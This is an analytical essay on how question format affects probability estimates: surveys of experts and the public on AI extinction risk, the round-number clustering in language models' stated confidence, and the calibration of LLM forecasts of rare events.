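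Someone who makes this mistake on the extinction question could write a larger X to express a larger risk. The follow-up survey may have prevented some of these mistakes by giving examples, such as 1 in 2 for a coin toss and 1 in 300,000 for a death by lightning. The mistake is also too small to explain the whole result. Writing 1 in 7,400 instead of 1 in 135 understates the risk by a factor of 55, but the median for AI extinction fell by a factor more than 10,000 times as large.

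Cohen and colleagues advise against comparing the size of answers given in different formats, though they think researchers may be able to compare how the answers rank. The extinction survey fits that advice. Its estimates for extinction from AI and from any cause both fell enormously with the change of format, but the AI estimate remained about half the other.

### Are high expert estimates an artifact?

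For one commenter on the institute's announcement, the public survey raised the question of whether high estimates of AI extinction are merely a product of the percentage scale. The argument needs three premises:

1. The form of a question can change estimates of extinction by orders of magnitude.
2. Experts are affected in the same way as the public.
3. The "1 in X" answers are nearer the truth than the percentages.

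If all three are true, the experts' median of 3% should not worry anyone much, because dividing it by the public's factor of 600,000 gives 1 in 20 million.

There is some evidence of a large effect on the public, but not much. AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that researchers seem to have observed a drop of this size only once. Greenberg's surveys make it more believable that a median can move that far, but his two extreme results came from the same question. The dot results suggest that format alone has a much smaller effect. So the premise holds for the public if "the form of a question" includes the examples that come with it, but nobody has established it for the percentage scale by itself.

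If the examples caused most of the shift in the estimates, the percentage scale is not the main cause, and a different list of examples might have produced a different answer in either format.

### Do experts respond as the public did?

An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, argued that the format probably affected tournament participants less. Most experts had already formed considered views about the risks, and superforecasters are used to moving between odds and percentages.

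The critic accepted that superforecasters and experts are less affected by the response format than the public, but asked how much less. The question is fair, because a smaller effect could still be very large. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new format lowered the superforecasters' estimates by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four. Both groups would still be less sensitive than the public, but the superforecasters' estimate would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' from 3% to about 1 in 330,000. The well-known gap between the two groups would be slightly reversed.

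The tournament does show that specialists' views are hard to change by argument. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. The AI experts' median for AI extinction halved, from 6% to 3%. But this doesn't show that their estimates would resist a new response scale, because an expert may be quite unwilling to abandon the view that AI is dangerous and still have no settled number for the risk.

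The specialists also used very small percentages when they thought them appropriate. The AI experts' median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.02%, and the superforecasters' was 0.0001%. These answers are good evidence that the scale did not impose a simple floor near 1%. The scale could still have distorted their estimates, because the public also gave a tiny percentage for 2030 and then lowered its estimate for 2100.

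If the experts' estimates are too high, the response scale is only one possible reason. Another is who took part, which changing the response format would not correct. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed a much larger number of experts for its Expert Survey on Progress in AI. It wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied.

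Each respondent received one of three versions of an extinction question at random. One asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI, and the third added a limit of 100 years. Every respondent also received a question about extremely bad outcomes, with extinction as an example. The median was 10% on one of these four questions and 5% on the other three.

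AI Impacts reasonably concludes that the result does not depend on one wording. But the four versions of the question varied the event and the deadline, not the response scale. If percentages inflate researchers' answers, they could have inflated all four. The outcome is also broader than extinction, so a researcher can answer 5% without thinking there is a 5% chance that everyone dies.

The separate question also makes very small probabilities awkward to enter. In the 2022 edition, respondents had to divide 100% among several outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Anyone who wanted to give the worst outcome one chance in a million had to make the others add up to 99.9999%, which is harder than typing 0, 1 or 5.

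AI Impacts disputes the suggestion that researchers who say 5% mean something far smaller. Someone who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see how they would end up at 5%. That is a good reply to the claim that researchers were rounding to whole percentages. It works less well if they were rounding to multiples of five, as many survey respondents do, because the lowest answer is then 5% for anyone who refuses to write zero.

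It also assumes that the researcher starts with a definite small number. Members of the public apparently did not, since their median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause was 5% at first and 1 in 15 million later, and rounding cannot turn 1 in 15 million into 5%.

The high answers are harder to explain as artifacts. AI Impacts asks what 10% or 50% would mean if 5% meant less than 1%. On the question with a median of 10%, at least half the respondents answered 10% or more, so the median would still be 10% even if every smaller answer really meant one in a million. For the median to be an artifact, many people who wrote 10% must also have meant something tiny, which is possible but needs separate evidence.

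Respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities than other respondents. AI Impacts also reasons that if examples of rare events corrected people's estimates, those who had thought more about the subject would have already met such examples and given lower numbers. This is only weak evidence against the artifact argument, because people who find AI dangerous are also more likely to spend time thinking about it, and thinking about AI need not involve comparing its risk with that of a lightning strike.

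Together, these replies make it unlikely that the percentage scale fully explains the researchers' figures of 5% and 10%. They don't show how much the scale contributed, because all the answers used the same kind of scale.

### Is 1 in 30 million nearer the truth?

Even if experts lowered their answers as much as the public did, the lower answers would not necessarily be more accurate. The follow-up gave people a list of low numbers, which can bias answers downward just as a scale from 0 to 100 can bias them upward.

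The institute later tested part of this by removing the lowest reference events from the list. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that several respondents then chose the lowest number that remained. He thought they might be badly miscalibrated, or might only be trying to say that the risk was very low. In either case, their answer depends on where the researchers ended the list. Ending it at 1 in 300,000 instead of 1 in 10 million makes the answer 33 times higher.

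The public's estimate for extinction from any cause can be checked the way Feynman checked management's figure for the Shuttle. If a risk of 1 in 15 million between 2022 and 2100 stayed the same in every later 78-year period, humanity would have an expected future of about 1.2 billion years, which is longer than animals have existed. That risk would have to cover war, engineered diseases and asteroids as well as AI. The estimate looks much too low, which is a reason to distrust the "1 in X" answers in general, although it cannot show that the separate figure for AI is wrong.

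Percentages can also distort estimates of rare events. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%. In most settings, that estimate would not count as optimistic. She may have meant something like "unlikely" and chosen a percentage that sounded right.

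An exercise in the same interview shows that reference events can also raise an estimate. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the US would die from a bee or wasp sting, in the form "1 in X". She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000, so her first answer was at least 20 times too low and her second was close.

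This is one person's guess, but it shows how an example can help. Lightning is comparable to bee stings, and it gave Rodriguez a reason to revise her estimate. It is much less clear what anyone can learn from lightning about extinction caused by AI, which has no past frequency and no obvious comparable event.

We also can't use accuracy on short-range questions to decide which extinction estimates to believe. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no correlation between accuracy on those questions and estimates of long-term risk. Lower forecasts were not always more accurate. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. One such event does not refute a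 2.3% forecast, but the superforecasters also gave lower probabilities than the experts to the outcomes on three other AI benchmarks.

The third premise is the weakest. The "1 in X" answers show that the public's percentages were unstable, and an unstable estimate can be too high or too low.

### An experiment that would separate format from examples

The obvious next step is to ask experts and superforecasters the "1 in X" question. In September 2024 Karger said his institute had not done this but might. The institute had already listed finding better ways to elicit low-probability forecasts as a research aim in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, and in 2025 it still listed methods for improving such forecasts as forthcoming work. There seems to be no published result for either group, so the second premise remains untested.

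Repeating the public survey with experts would show whether their answers change, but not why. To find the cause, researchers would have to vary the format and the examples separately. One commenter on the announcement proposed two of the missing combinations, percentages with rare examples (such as 0.0003% for lightning) and "1 in X" with common examples (such as a 1-in-6 roll of a die). The table shows the full design, with the public's medians for AI extinction where they exist.

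| Examples shown | Percentage, decimals allowed | "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | no result |
| Common events, none rarer than 1 in 100 | no result | no result |
| Events as rare as 1 in 10 million | no result | 1 in 30 million |

If answers differ between the columns within a row, the format is responsible. If they differ between the rows within a column, the examples are. The two known results are in opposite corners. On a scale of factors of ten, the distance between them is

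log₁₀(0.02) − log₁₀(1/30,000,000) ≈ 5.8

and this total combines the effect of the format, the effect of the examples, any effect they have only in combination, and the effect of asking the same people twice. Assigning new respondents to the six groups at random would remove the last of these.

The experiment should also include risks with known frequencies, such as death from a bee sting. Karger suggests this kind of test because it shows which way of asking gives more accurate answers, which the extinction question cannot do. A short comprehension check would also help, because anyone who thinks that 1 in 2,000 is more likely than 1 in 200 will give misleading answers in the right-hand column. Cohen and colleagues' results suggest that this confusion could be common, at least among students.

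The tournament was too small for such a design. Only 29 AI experts answered the question about AI extinction by 2100, or fewer than five per group. The 2023 survey of AI researchers would have provided about 460 per group, and AI Impacts already assigns question wordings at random, so it could do the same with scales. The researchers should publish the full spread of answers for each group as well as the median, given how far Greenberg's medians moved between samples of 200.

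## Why language models state a few round numbers

The response scale shapes the probabilities that language models give, as it does for people. Dai and Wang tested this on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of Meta's Llama 4 models and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects (MMLU), 1,319 school math problems (GSM8K) and 817 questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). After each answer, the model had to rate its confidence with a whole number, normally from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty").

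On that scale, the three most common ratings made up 78.2% to 92.1% of each model's answers. In the table, the stated error risk is 100 minus the model's most common rating, and the last column shows how often answers with that rating were wrong.

| Model | Commonest rating (share of answers) | Three commonest ratings | Different ratings used | Stated error risk | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
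| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 78.2% | 28 | 10% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 81.5% | 24 | 10% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1%) | 85.3% | 21 | 5% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51.2%) | 88.6% | 19 | 5% | 17% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (55.8%) | 90.3% | 15 | 0% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 92.1% | 17 | 0% | 21% |

Xiong and colleagues had already reported this clustering in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), where most ratings were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. Such ratings can still be useful. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found that the numbers ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude stated were usually better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned internally to their answers, often with about half the calibration error.

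The pattern also appears in smaller models. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B classify the sentiment of short texts. The model used eight different confidence ratings and gave more than half of its answers exactly 95. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) gave 524 trivia questions to seven small models. On average, the models rated 91.7% of their answers at 95 or higher, though most of the models got at least 24% of the questions wrong.

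### Stated certainty as an erased error risk

A confidence of 100 implies a zero chance that the answer is wrong. For every 1,000 questions, Gemini rated 684 answers at 100, and about 144 of those were wrong. If a company had its staff check only the answers rated below 100, nobody would check those 144.

Rounding cannot explain an error this large. On a whole-percentage scale, a correctly rounded 100 covers error risks of up to 0.5%, and the actual rate was about 40 times that. Gemini's ratings are badly miscalibrated as well as coarse, and a finer scale would not necessarily fix the miscalibration. GPT-5.2's most common rating corresponded to a 5% risk of error rather than zero, but the actual rate was 15%.

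A rating of 100 from Gemini was also very little help in deciding which answers to trust. Answers with that rating were right 79% of the time, compared with 78% for all of Gemini's answers.

The exact figures are open to doubt because some of them conflict. Dai and Wang report an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. But so many of Gemini's wrong answers share the top rating that its AUROC could not exceed about 0.62, even if it had ranked all its other answers perfectly. The figures for Qwen3-30B also conflict, with a reported AUROC of 0.74 and a maximum of about 0.69.

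The accuracies on the school math problems, from 62% to 78%, also look low for models of this generation. Automatic scoring can cause this by marking right answers as wrong. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), Cacioli reports that his scoring program had missed 53% of one model's correct answers, often because the answer was inside a longer sentence.

Even so, scoring mistakes probably don't account for all the errors among answers rated 100. On the multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which are the easiest to score, 17% of the answers that Gemini rated 100 were marked wrong. If half of those were scoring mistakes, about one in twelve answers with a stated risk of zero would still be wrong.

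### Measuring self-knowledge with meta-d'

To compare scales, Dai and Wang measured how well a model's ratings separate its right answers from its wrong ones. They used meta-d' ("meta-d-prime"), a measure from psychology that builds on an older one called d'.

Suppose a listener has to say whether each of many recordings contains a faint tone. She says yes to 84% of the recordings that contain it and to 16% of those that don't. Her d' is

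d' = Φ⁻¹(0.84) − Φ⁻¹(0.16) ≈ 1 − (−1) = 2

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The better she can hear the tone, the higher her d'.

She then rates her confidence in each answer. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) defines meta-d' as the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the ratings she gave. If her d' and meta-d' are both 2, her ratings use all the evidence she had. If her meta-d' is 1, her ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with half her sensitivity. The M-ratio is meta-d' divided by d', so it is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. On the 0–100 scale, the models in Dai and Wang's study had M-ratios from 0.62 for Qwen3-30B to 0.92 for GPT-5.2.

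The measure is designed to ignore whether the ratings are too high overall. Servajean and Servajean give the example of someone who rates every right answer 100 and every wrong answer 99. Her ratings separate the two groups perfectly, so her meta-d' is as high as it can be. But anyone who read her 99 as a 1% risk of error would be mistaken, because every answer she rates 99 is wrong. A good M-ratio therefore doesn't show whether a small stated risk is accurate.

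Cacioli objects that meta-d' requires a task with two possible answers, such as yes or no, and that open questions don't have that structure. Without it, researchers calculate both d' and meta-d' from the same table of ratings and outcomes. This objection seems to apply to Dai and Wang, whose formulas use the confidence ratings for both quantities. Their M-ratios then compare the ratings at one cutoff with the ratings at another, rather than with performance on the task.

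The M-ratio can also be unstable. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) ran a model at two levels of numerical precision and used both AUROC and M-ratio to rank four subject areas by how well the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC ranking was the same at both levels, but the two M-ratio rankings were uncorrelated. So a change from 0.92 to 0.95 deserves little weight, though a fall from 0.92 to 0.69 is harder to dismiss.

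### A 0–20 scale with steps of 5%

Dai and Wang tried five scales that started at zero, and added an older model, Llama-3-8B, to this part of the study. The choice of scale changed the accuracy of the six main models' answers by less than one percentage point. The table gives the average M-ratio for each scale and the smallest nonzero error risk it allows.

| Scale | Average M-ratio | Smallest non-zero error risk | Multiple of a 1-in-10,000 risk |
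|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.70 | 20% | 2,000 |
| 0–10 | 0.77 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 0–20 | 0.82 | 5% | 500 |
| 0–50 | 0.77 | 2% | 200 |
| 0–100 | 0.76 | 1% | 100 |

Every model did best on the 0–20 scale, and Dai and Wang recommend it as an alternative to 0–100. This looks like bad advice for rare events. If a model thinks the chance of a mistake is 1 in 10,000, its closest options are 20, which implies no risk, and 19, which implies a 5% risk, 500 times too high. The 0–100 scale would at least let it answer 99, which implies a 1% risk.

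The two findings are compatible because they concern different sizes of risk. The models got between 19% and 32% of the questions wrong, so a useful rating mostly had to distinguish answers with, say, a 10% risk of error from those with a 40% risk. Steps of 5 percentage points are fine enough for that. The models also used more of the options on the 0–20 scale. On the MMLU questions, GPT-5.2's ratings were about as varied as if it had used three numbers equally often on the 0–100 scale and seven on the 0–20 scale.

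As with the Good Judgment Project's forecasts, there were too few questions to show what the larger steps cost near certainty.

The gain on ordinary questions may also be smaller than it looks. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across bins of answers. With bins of equal width, switching to the 0–20 scale reduced GPT-5.2's calibration error on MMLU from 0.082 to 0.054. With bins that each held the same number of answers, it fell only from 0.051 to 0.048. Llama 4 Maverick showed the same pattern. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from the choice of bins.

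### Raised lower bounds and odd ranges

Another set of tests kept 100 as the top of the scale but raised the bottom to 20, 40 or 60, which then meant "no confidence at all". A model that used the 60–100 scale correctly would replace an old rating of 50 with 80 and an old 90 with 96.

A lower bound of 20 made little difference, but a bound of 60 reduced every model's M-ratio. GPT-5.2 fell from 0.92 to 0.69 and Qwen3-30B from 0.62 to 0.43. The models crowded their ratings closer together near the top of the new range instead of spreading them over it. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's ratings covered only 3.1% of the range, or little more than one point out of 40.

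Dai and Wang also used ranges with unfamiliar endpoints (0–73, 14–86 and 7–79). Multiples of five made up 69% to 83% of the ratings on these ranges, although about one in five of the numbers in them is a multiple of five. On the ordinary scale, the share was 89% to 97%, depending on the model. The M-ratios were lower on the unfamiliar ranges.

The hardest range, 3–38, contains few prominent round numbers, yet multiples of five still accounted for 58% to 68% of the ratings. Between 9% and 21% of the ratings fell clearly outside the permitted range. Even replacing 0–100 with 0–97 slightly lowered every model's M-ratio, which suggests that the number 100 itself attracts ratings.

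### Round numbers in training text

Dai and Wang attribute models' preference for round numbers to how common these numbers are in training text. A model learns to predict the next token, and people who state their confidence as a percentage usually choose a number such as 90 or 95. A model would then be likely to produce one of those numbers when a prompt ends with "Confidence", whatever its chance of being right.

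To test this, Dai and Wang looked at the token probabilities of Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B just before each model wrote its rating. On the 0–100 scale, multiples of five held 92.4% and 94.1% of the probability the researchers examined. On the 0–20 scale, the shares fell to 67.3% and 69.8%. The more probability a model put on round numbers, the more often it wrote them, with correlations above 0.9.

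This shows that the preference exists before the model picks a number, but not where it comes from. A strong correlation is almost guaranteed, because the model chooses its rating from those same probabilities. A direct test would require counting how often each number follows a statement of confidence in the training text, then checking whether the counts predict the ratings.

Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of tokens more random, had only a small effect. At a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, 94.2% of GPT-5.2's ratings on the MMLU questions were multiples of five. At a temperature of 1, 88.1% were.

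The overall frequency of numbers in text cannot be the whole explanation. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) finds that models trained to follow instructions avoid round numbers when they pick a number freely, while models without that training do not. If round numbers were simply the easiest to produce, models should favor them in that task too. *Benford's Curse* (2025) investigates whether the uneven frequency of digits in training text biases the digits that models generate. Such a bias would not by itself explain the popular confidence ratings, because most of them begin with 9, while the most common first digit under Benford's law is 1.

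The explanation works better if it is based on how often a number appears in a particular kind of sentence. People round when they state their confidence, but try to look random when they "pick any number". This also fits *CBEval* (2024), where models that graded student essays preferred multiples of five and chose 65 out of 100 most often, since people round grades too. The essay result matters for risk estimates because it shows that models also favor round numbers when they judge something other than their own answers.

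Training that rewards calibration does not easily remove the habit. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that three more models put fewer than 5% of their ratings below 50%, and gave high ratings to wrong answers too. It then trained one of them, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the Brier score. For each possible rating i, the pressure to use it more or less often is

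πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

Here πᵢ is the probability that the model currently gives rating i, uᵢ is the average reward for giving it, and J is the average reward over all ratings. If the model gives a rating once in 1,000 answers, πᵢ is 0.001 and the pressure is tiny, even if that rating would earn a high reward. The trained model's calibration improved, mainly because it shifted answers among the few ratings it already used, but it became no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On a harder set of math problems, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

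The same formula applies to any number a model rarely writes. If a model almost never writes "0.01%", this kind of training would give it little chance to learn when that figure is right.

### Is the model's own sense of certainty coarse?

A model that states round numbers might have a finer judgment that it doesn't report, or its judgment might be as coarse as the numbers. A model that can only distinguish "fairly sure" from "very sure" would have no use for 101 ratings. People sometimes say that a round number is what they actually believe, and the same could be true of models.

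The study by Merdjanovska and colleagues tests this most directly. It uses the probabilities a model assigns to possible digits in a rating as well as the digits it writes. If a model writes 95 but gives the first digit an 80% chance of being 9 and a 20% chance of being 8, the weighted rating is 93. Across four sets of texts, Qwen3-32B wrote at most 12 different ratings per set, while the weighted method produced between 630 and 2,227.

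The extra values carried some information that the single written number lost. To get at least 98% accuracy on the sentiment task, a user would have had to discard the 39.7% of answers with the lowest written ratings, but only the 28.1% with the lowest weighted ratings. But AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670 on average, and the calibration error hardly changed.

Researchers have also looked for graded information in the internal activity of small models. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* found separate internal directions for accuracy and stated confidence. The accuracy signal had a correlation of 0.80 with how often a model got each question right in 50 attempts, which is hard to explain if the model has only two or three levels of certainty. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that internal activity gives AUROCs of 0.6 to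 0.8 on questions where the stated confidence is close to useless. In both studies, researchers trained a separate program to find the signal, so the results show that the information is there but not that the model can use it when it writes a number.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, give better evidence about what a model bases its stated confidence on. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B. For a question the model had answered with high confidence, they replaced the model's internal activity just after the answer with activity from a low-confidence question. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The reverse swap raised it. So the model forms an assessment while it answers, before it writes a rating, and the rating depends on that assessment as well as on habit.

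However, a model's stated confidence may reflect its willingness to commit to an answer more than the answer's accuracy. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested eight models. Each model answered questions and rated its confidence, then saw each answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". In 46 comparisons, the ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC.

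In Gemma 4 31B, internal activity just after an answer predicted whether the model would later stand by that answer with an AUROC of about 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only about 0.66. On one set of questions, the same model gave a confidence of exactly 100 more than 98% of the time. A rating of 100 might therefore mean only that the model would stand by its answer, even if the risk of error is substantial.

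Together, these studies make it unlikely that models round only because their internal signals are coarse. The signals are finer than the ratings, and some of the detail disappears when the model writes a number. But a fine signal isn't necessarily accurate, and none of these experiments tested whether a model can distinguish a 1-in-1,000 risk of error from a 1-in-10,000 risk.

### From quiz answers to rare events

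Nearly all of this evidence concerns a model's confidence in its own quiz answers. For the chance of an accident or a side effect, the model's training text may contain the figure, perhaps written as "1 in 10,000", and the model could repeat it without judging its own certainty. The token-frequency explanation predicts this, because a number that often appears in discussions of a risk should be easy for the model to produce. It also predicts that models will do worse on unfamiliar risks, for which they have no published figure to repeat and may give 1% or 5% instead. Dai and Wang's experiments test neither prediction.

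The instructions also required whole numbers, so the models could not have stated an error risk of 0.1%. In a pilot without that requirement, about 8% of the ratings were decimals or ranges such as "85–90". Most ratings would apparently have been whole numbers anyway, but few answers to the questions used needed a more precise rating.

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) studies questions closer to estimates about the world. Each question describes a scene and asks how likely a further statement about it is. Jhang tested models including recent ones such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. He compared asking for one probability with asking for five possible values, each with a weight, and taking the weighted average. In all 15 model set-ups, the single estimates fell at the ends of the scale more often than the weighted averages did, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points.

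Part of that difference is arithmetic, since a weighted average of five numbers is exactly 100 only if every number with any weight is 100. Nobody knows the true probabilities for these scenes, so the experiment cannot show which answers of 0 or 100 ruled out a real possibility and which were close enough.

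## Language models as forecasters of unlikely events

Researchers can check a model's forecasts of real or simulated events against what later happens. A model overestimates small probabilities if the events it puts at 2% happen less often than that, and underestimates them if those events happen more often. In the simulated worlds of ForecastBench-Sim, models greatly overestimated small probabilities. The evidence from real events is more mixed, and it is harder to interpret because two different faults can produce the same number.

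### Hedging and rounding below 5%

A forecaster hedges when she moves her estimate towards 50% out of caution. Hedging can look just like rounding. If a model's credence is 0.5% and it reports 2%, it may have hedged, or 2% may be the lowest probability it ever reports.

Given enough forecasts, a calibration plot can distinguish the two. It shows how often events happened at each stated probability, and perfectly calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. The table gives the frequencies expected from a forecaster who is perfect except for one of three faults. The hedger in the table divides all her log-odds by √3, or about 1.73.

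| Stated forecast | Hedging | Rounding to whole percentages | Whole percentages, never 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no forecasts | between 0% and 0.5% | no forecasts |
| 1% | 0.035% | about 1% | anywhere from 0% to 1.5% |
| 2% | 0.12% | about 2% | about 2% |
| 5% | 0.61% | about 5% | about 5% |

Hedging puts every point in this range below the diagonal. Rounding leaves the points close to the diagonal, with gaps between them, and puts the point at 0% slightly above it. A model that used only multiples of five, for example, would have two points in this range, at 0% and 5%. A floor lowers only the point for the model's lowest forecast. So if a model's 1% forecasts are much too high but its 4% and 5% forecasts are accurate, it has a floor, and if all three are too high, it hedges.

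In a plot with the usual ten bins, everything in the table ends up in one dot.

### Evidence that models hedge

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the first systems to nearly match the accuracy of a human crowd. The system searched for news and passed it to models of the GPT-4 generation. One of its developers, answering readers' questions, said that the models avoided extreme probabilities, such as those under 5%, even when the evidence supported them, but that this need not hurt calibration. That is right if half the events a model puts at 5% have a true chance of 1% and the other half have a true chance of 9%. If they all have a true chance of 1%, the forecasts are five times too high, and the calibration plot will show the error.

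*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of hedging. It describes a system built at Bridgewater, an investment firm, in which ten copies of a model search the news independently and each give a probability. A supervising model then looks into their disagreements, and a formula adjusts the result. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions taken from prediction markets and public datasets, the system had a Brier score of 0.1076. The median superforecaster forecast scored 0.1110, a difference that was not statistically significant.

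Before the adjustment, the forecasts clustered away from 0 and 1. Alur and colleagues think this probably comes from training on human feedback, and they found that changing the prompt did little to remove it.

In one example, OpenAI's o3 forecast whether César Cielo would still hold the 50-meter freestyle world record a month later. Because the record had stood for 14 years, o3 estimated a chance of about 0.13% per week that someone would break it, or roughly 0.6% over the month. Its final answer implied a 3% chance. In the last step, o3 lowered the probability that the record would survive from 98% to 97%, with the stated aim of hedging against unknowns. That is the smallest possible step in whole percentages, but it raised the implied risk by half, from 2% to 3%, so the coarse scale added to the effect of the hedging.

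The record was not broken, but that does not prove the forecast wrong. The month included the Paris Olympics, when swimmers are more likely to break records than in an ordinary month, so 3% may have been a better estimate than 0.6%.

### Platt scaling with a coefficient of √3

The formula that Alur and colleagues used is a form of Platt scaling, a standard method for adjusting the probabilities that a statistical model produces. It turns a stated probability p into a corrected one, q:

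q = p^α / (p^α + (1 − p)^α)

This is the same as multiplying the log-odds by α:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p))

With α above 1, the formula extremizes the forecasts. A more general version also adds a constant to the log-odds, which shifts all the forecasts up or down. Alur and colleagues left out the constant. To avoid tuning α to their own test questions, they set it to √3, a value from theoretical work by Neyman and Roughgarden.

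A forecast of 2% has log-odds of −3.89. Multiplying by 1.732 gives −6.74, and converting back gives 0.12%. The table shows the results for other forecasts.

| Stated | Corrected | Corrected, as 1 in X |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 33% | 3 |
| 10% | 2.2% | 46 |
| 5% | 0.61% | 165 |
| 2% | 0.12% | 847 |
| 1% | 0.035% | 2,862 |
| 0.1% | 0.00064% | 157,000 |
| 0% | 0% | – |

Like other extremizing methods, the formula leaves a stated 0% at 0%, and it doesn't increase the number of different values a model can give. If a model writes only whole percentages, 1% becomes 0.035% and 2% becomes 0.12%, but there is still no value between 0% and 0.035%.

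The correction lowers a report of 1% to about 0.035%. For the flight with a 1-in-10,000 risk, this reduces the overestimate from a factor of 100 to a factor of 3.5. But if the 1% report was accurate, the corrected estimate is too low by a factor of 29.

Across the 498 questions, the correction improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. This is good evidence that the forecasts were too cautious overall, but not evidence about small probabilities. The largest gains came from forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%. Scores could barely improve near the ends of the scale. For example, moving a correct forecast from 99.5% to 99.9% improves its score by only 0.000024.

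Lowering forecasts from 2% to 0.12% improves the expected Brier score only if fewer than about 1.06% of the forecasted events happen, the midpoint between the two numbers. A single event worsens the total score by as much as the correction improves it on 93 questions where nothing happens. A benchmark with a few dozen forecasts of 2% could easily contain no such event, and the correction would then look harmless.

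### Why the same correction made other forecasts worse

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied the same formula and coefficient to forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Their test set had 243 questions from prediction markets and 1,344 from datasets, and each group counted for half of the score. The correction worsened the Brier score by 1.68%, from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

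The most likely explanation is that the two teams corrected different inputs. Alur and colleagues corrected the average of ten runs. Yuan and colleagues also describe their input as an average, but the uncorrected score they give is that of a single run. Averaging raises small probabilities because an estimate near 0% can be wrong by much more upwards than downwards. If nine runs give 1% and one mistakenly gives 31%, the mean is 4%. Extremizing counteracts this increase, but a single run has not been raised by averaging, so extremizing it magnifies its random errors.

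Yuan and colleagues asked models about both an event and its opposite, and the results support this. If a model gives 30% to an event and 70% to its opposite, the formula moves both numbers by the same amount in opposite directions, so they still add up to 100%. If it gives 40% and 70%, the corrected numbers are 33% and 81%, and the total rises from 110% to 114%. In the test, the typical error of these totals was about 22 percentage points before the correction, and the correction raised their average squared error by 61%. By contrast, averaging ten runs cut the squared error by 76% and improved the Brier score by 6.57%. The study does not report the effect of applying the correction after averaging, which would settle the matter.

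Pooled human forecasts need a similar correction. Alur and colleagues found that the best coefficient was 1.72 (almost exactly √3) for the median superforecaster forecast and 2.27 for their own system. Pooling may therefore cause some of the apparent caution in language models' forecasts.

Question difficulty may also have mattered. The higher uncorrected score in the later study suggests that its questions were harder, and extremizing worsens any forecast on the wrong side of 50%. The prompt is a less likely explanation, because it included a warning to GPT-5.1 that the scoring would penalize overconfidence. That should have encouraged hedging and left more for extremizing to correct.

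The result could also be due to chance. Yuan and colleagues report no significance test for the 1.68%, and the significance tests in the earlier study compare whole forecasting systems, not forecasts with and without the correction.

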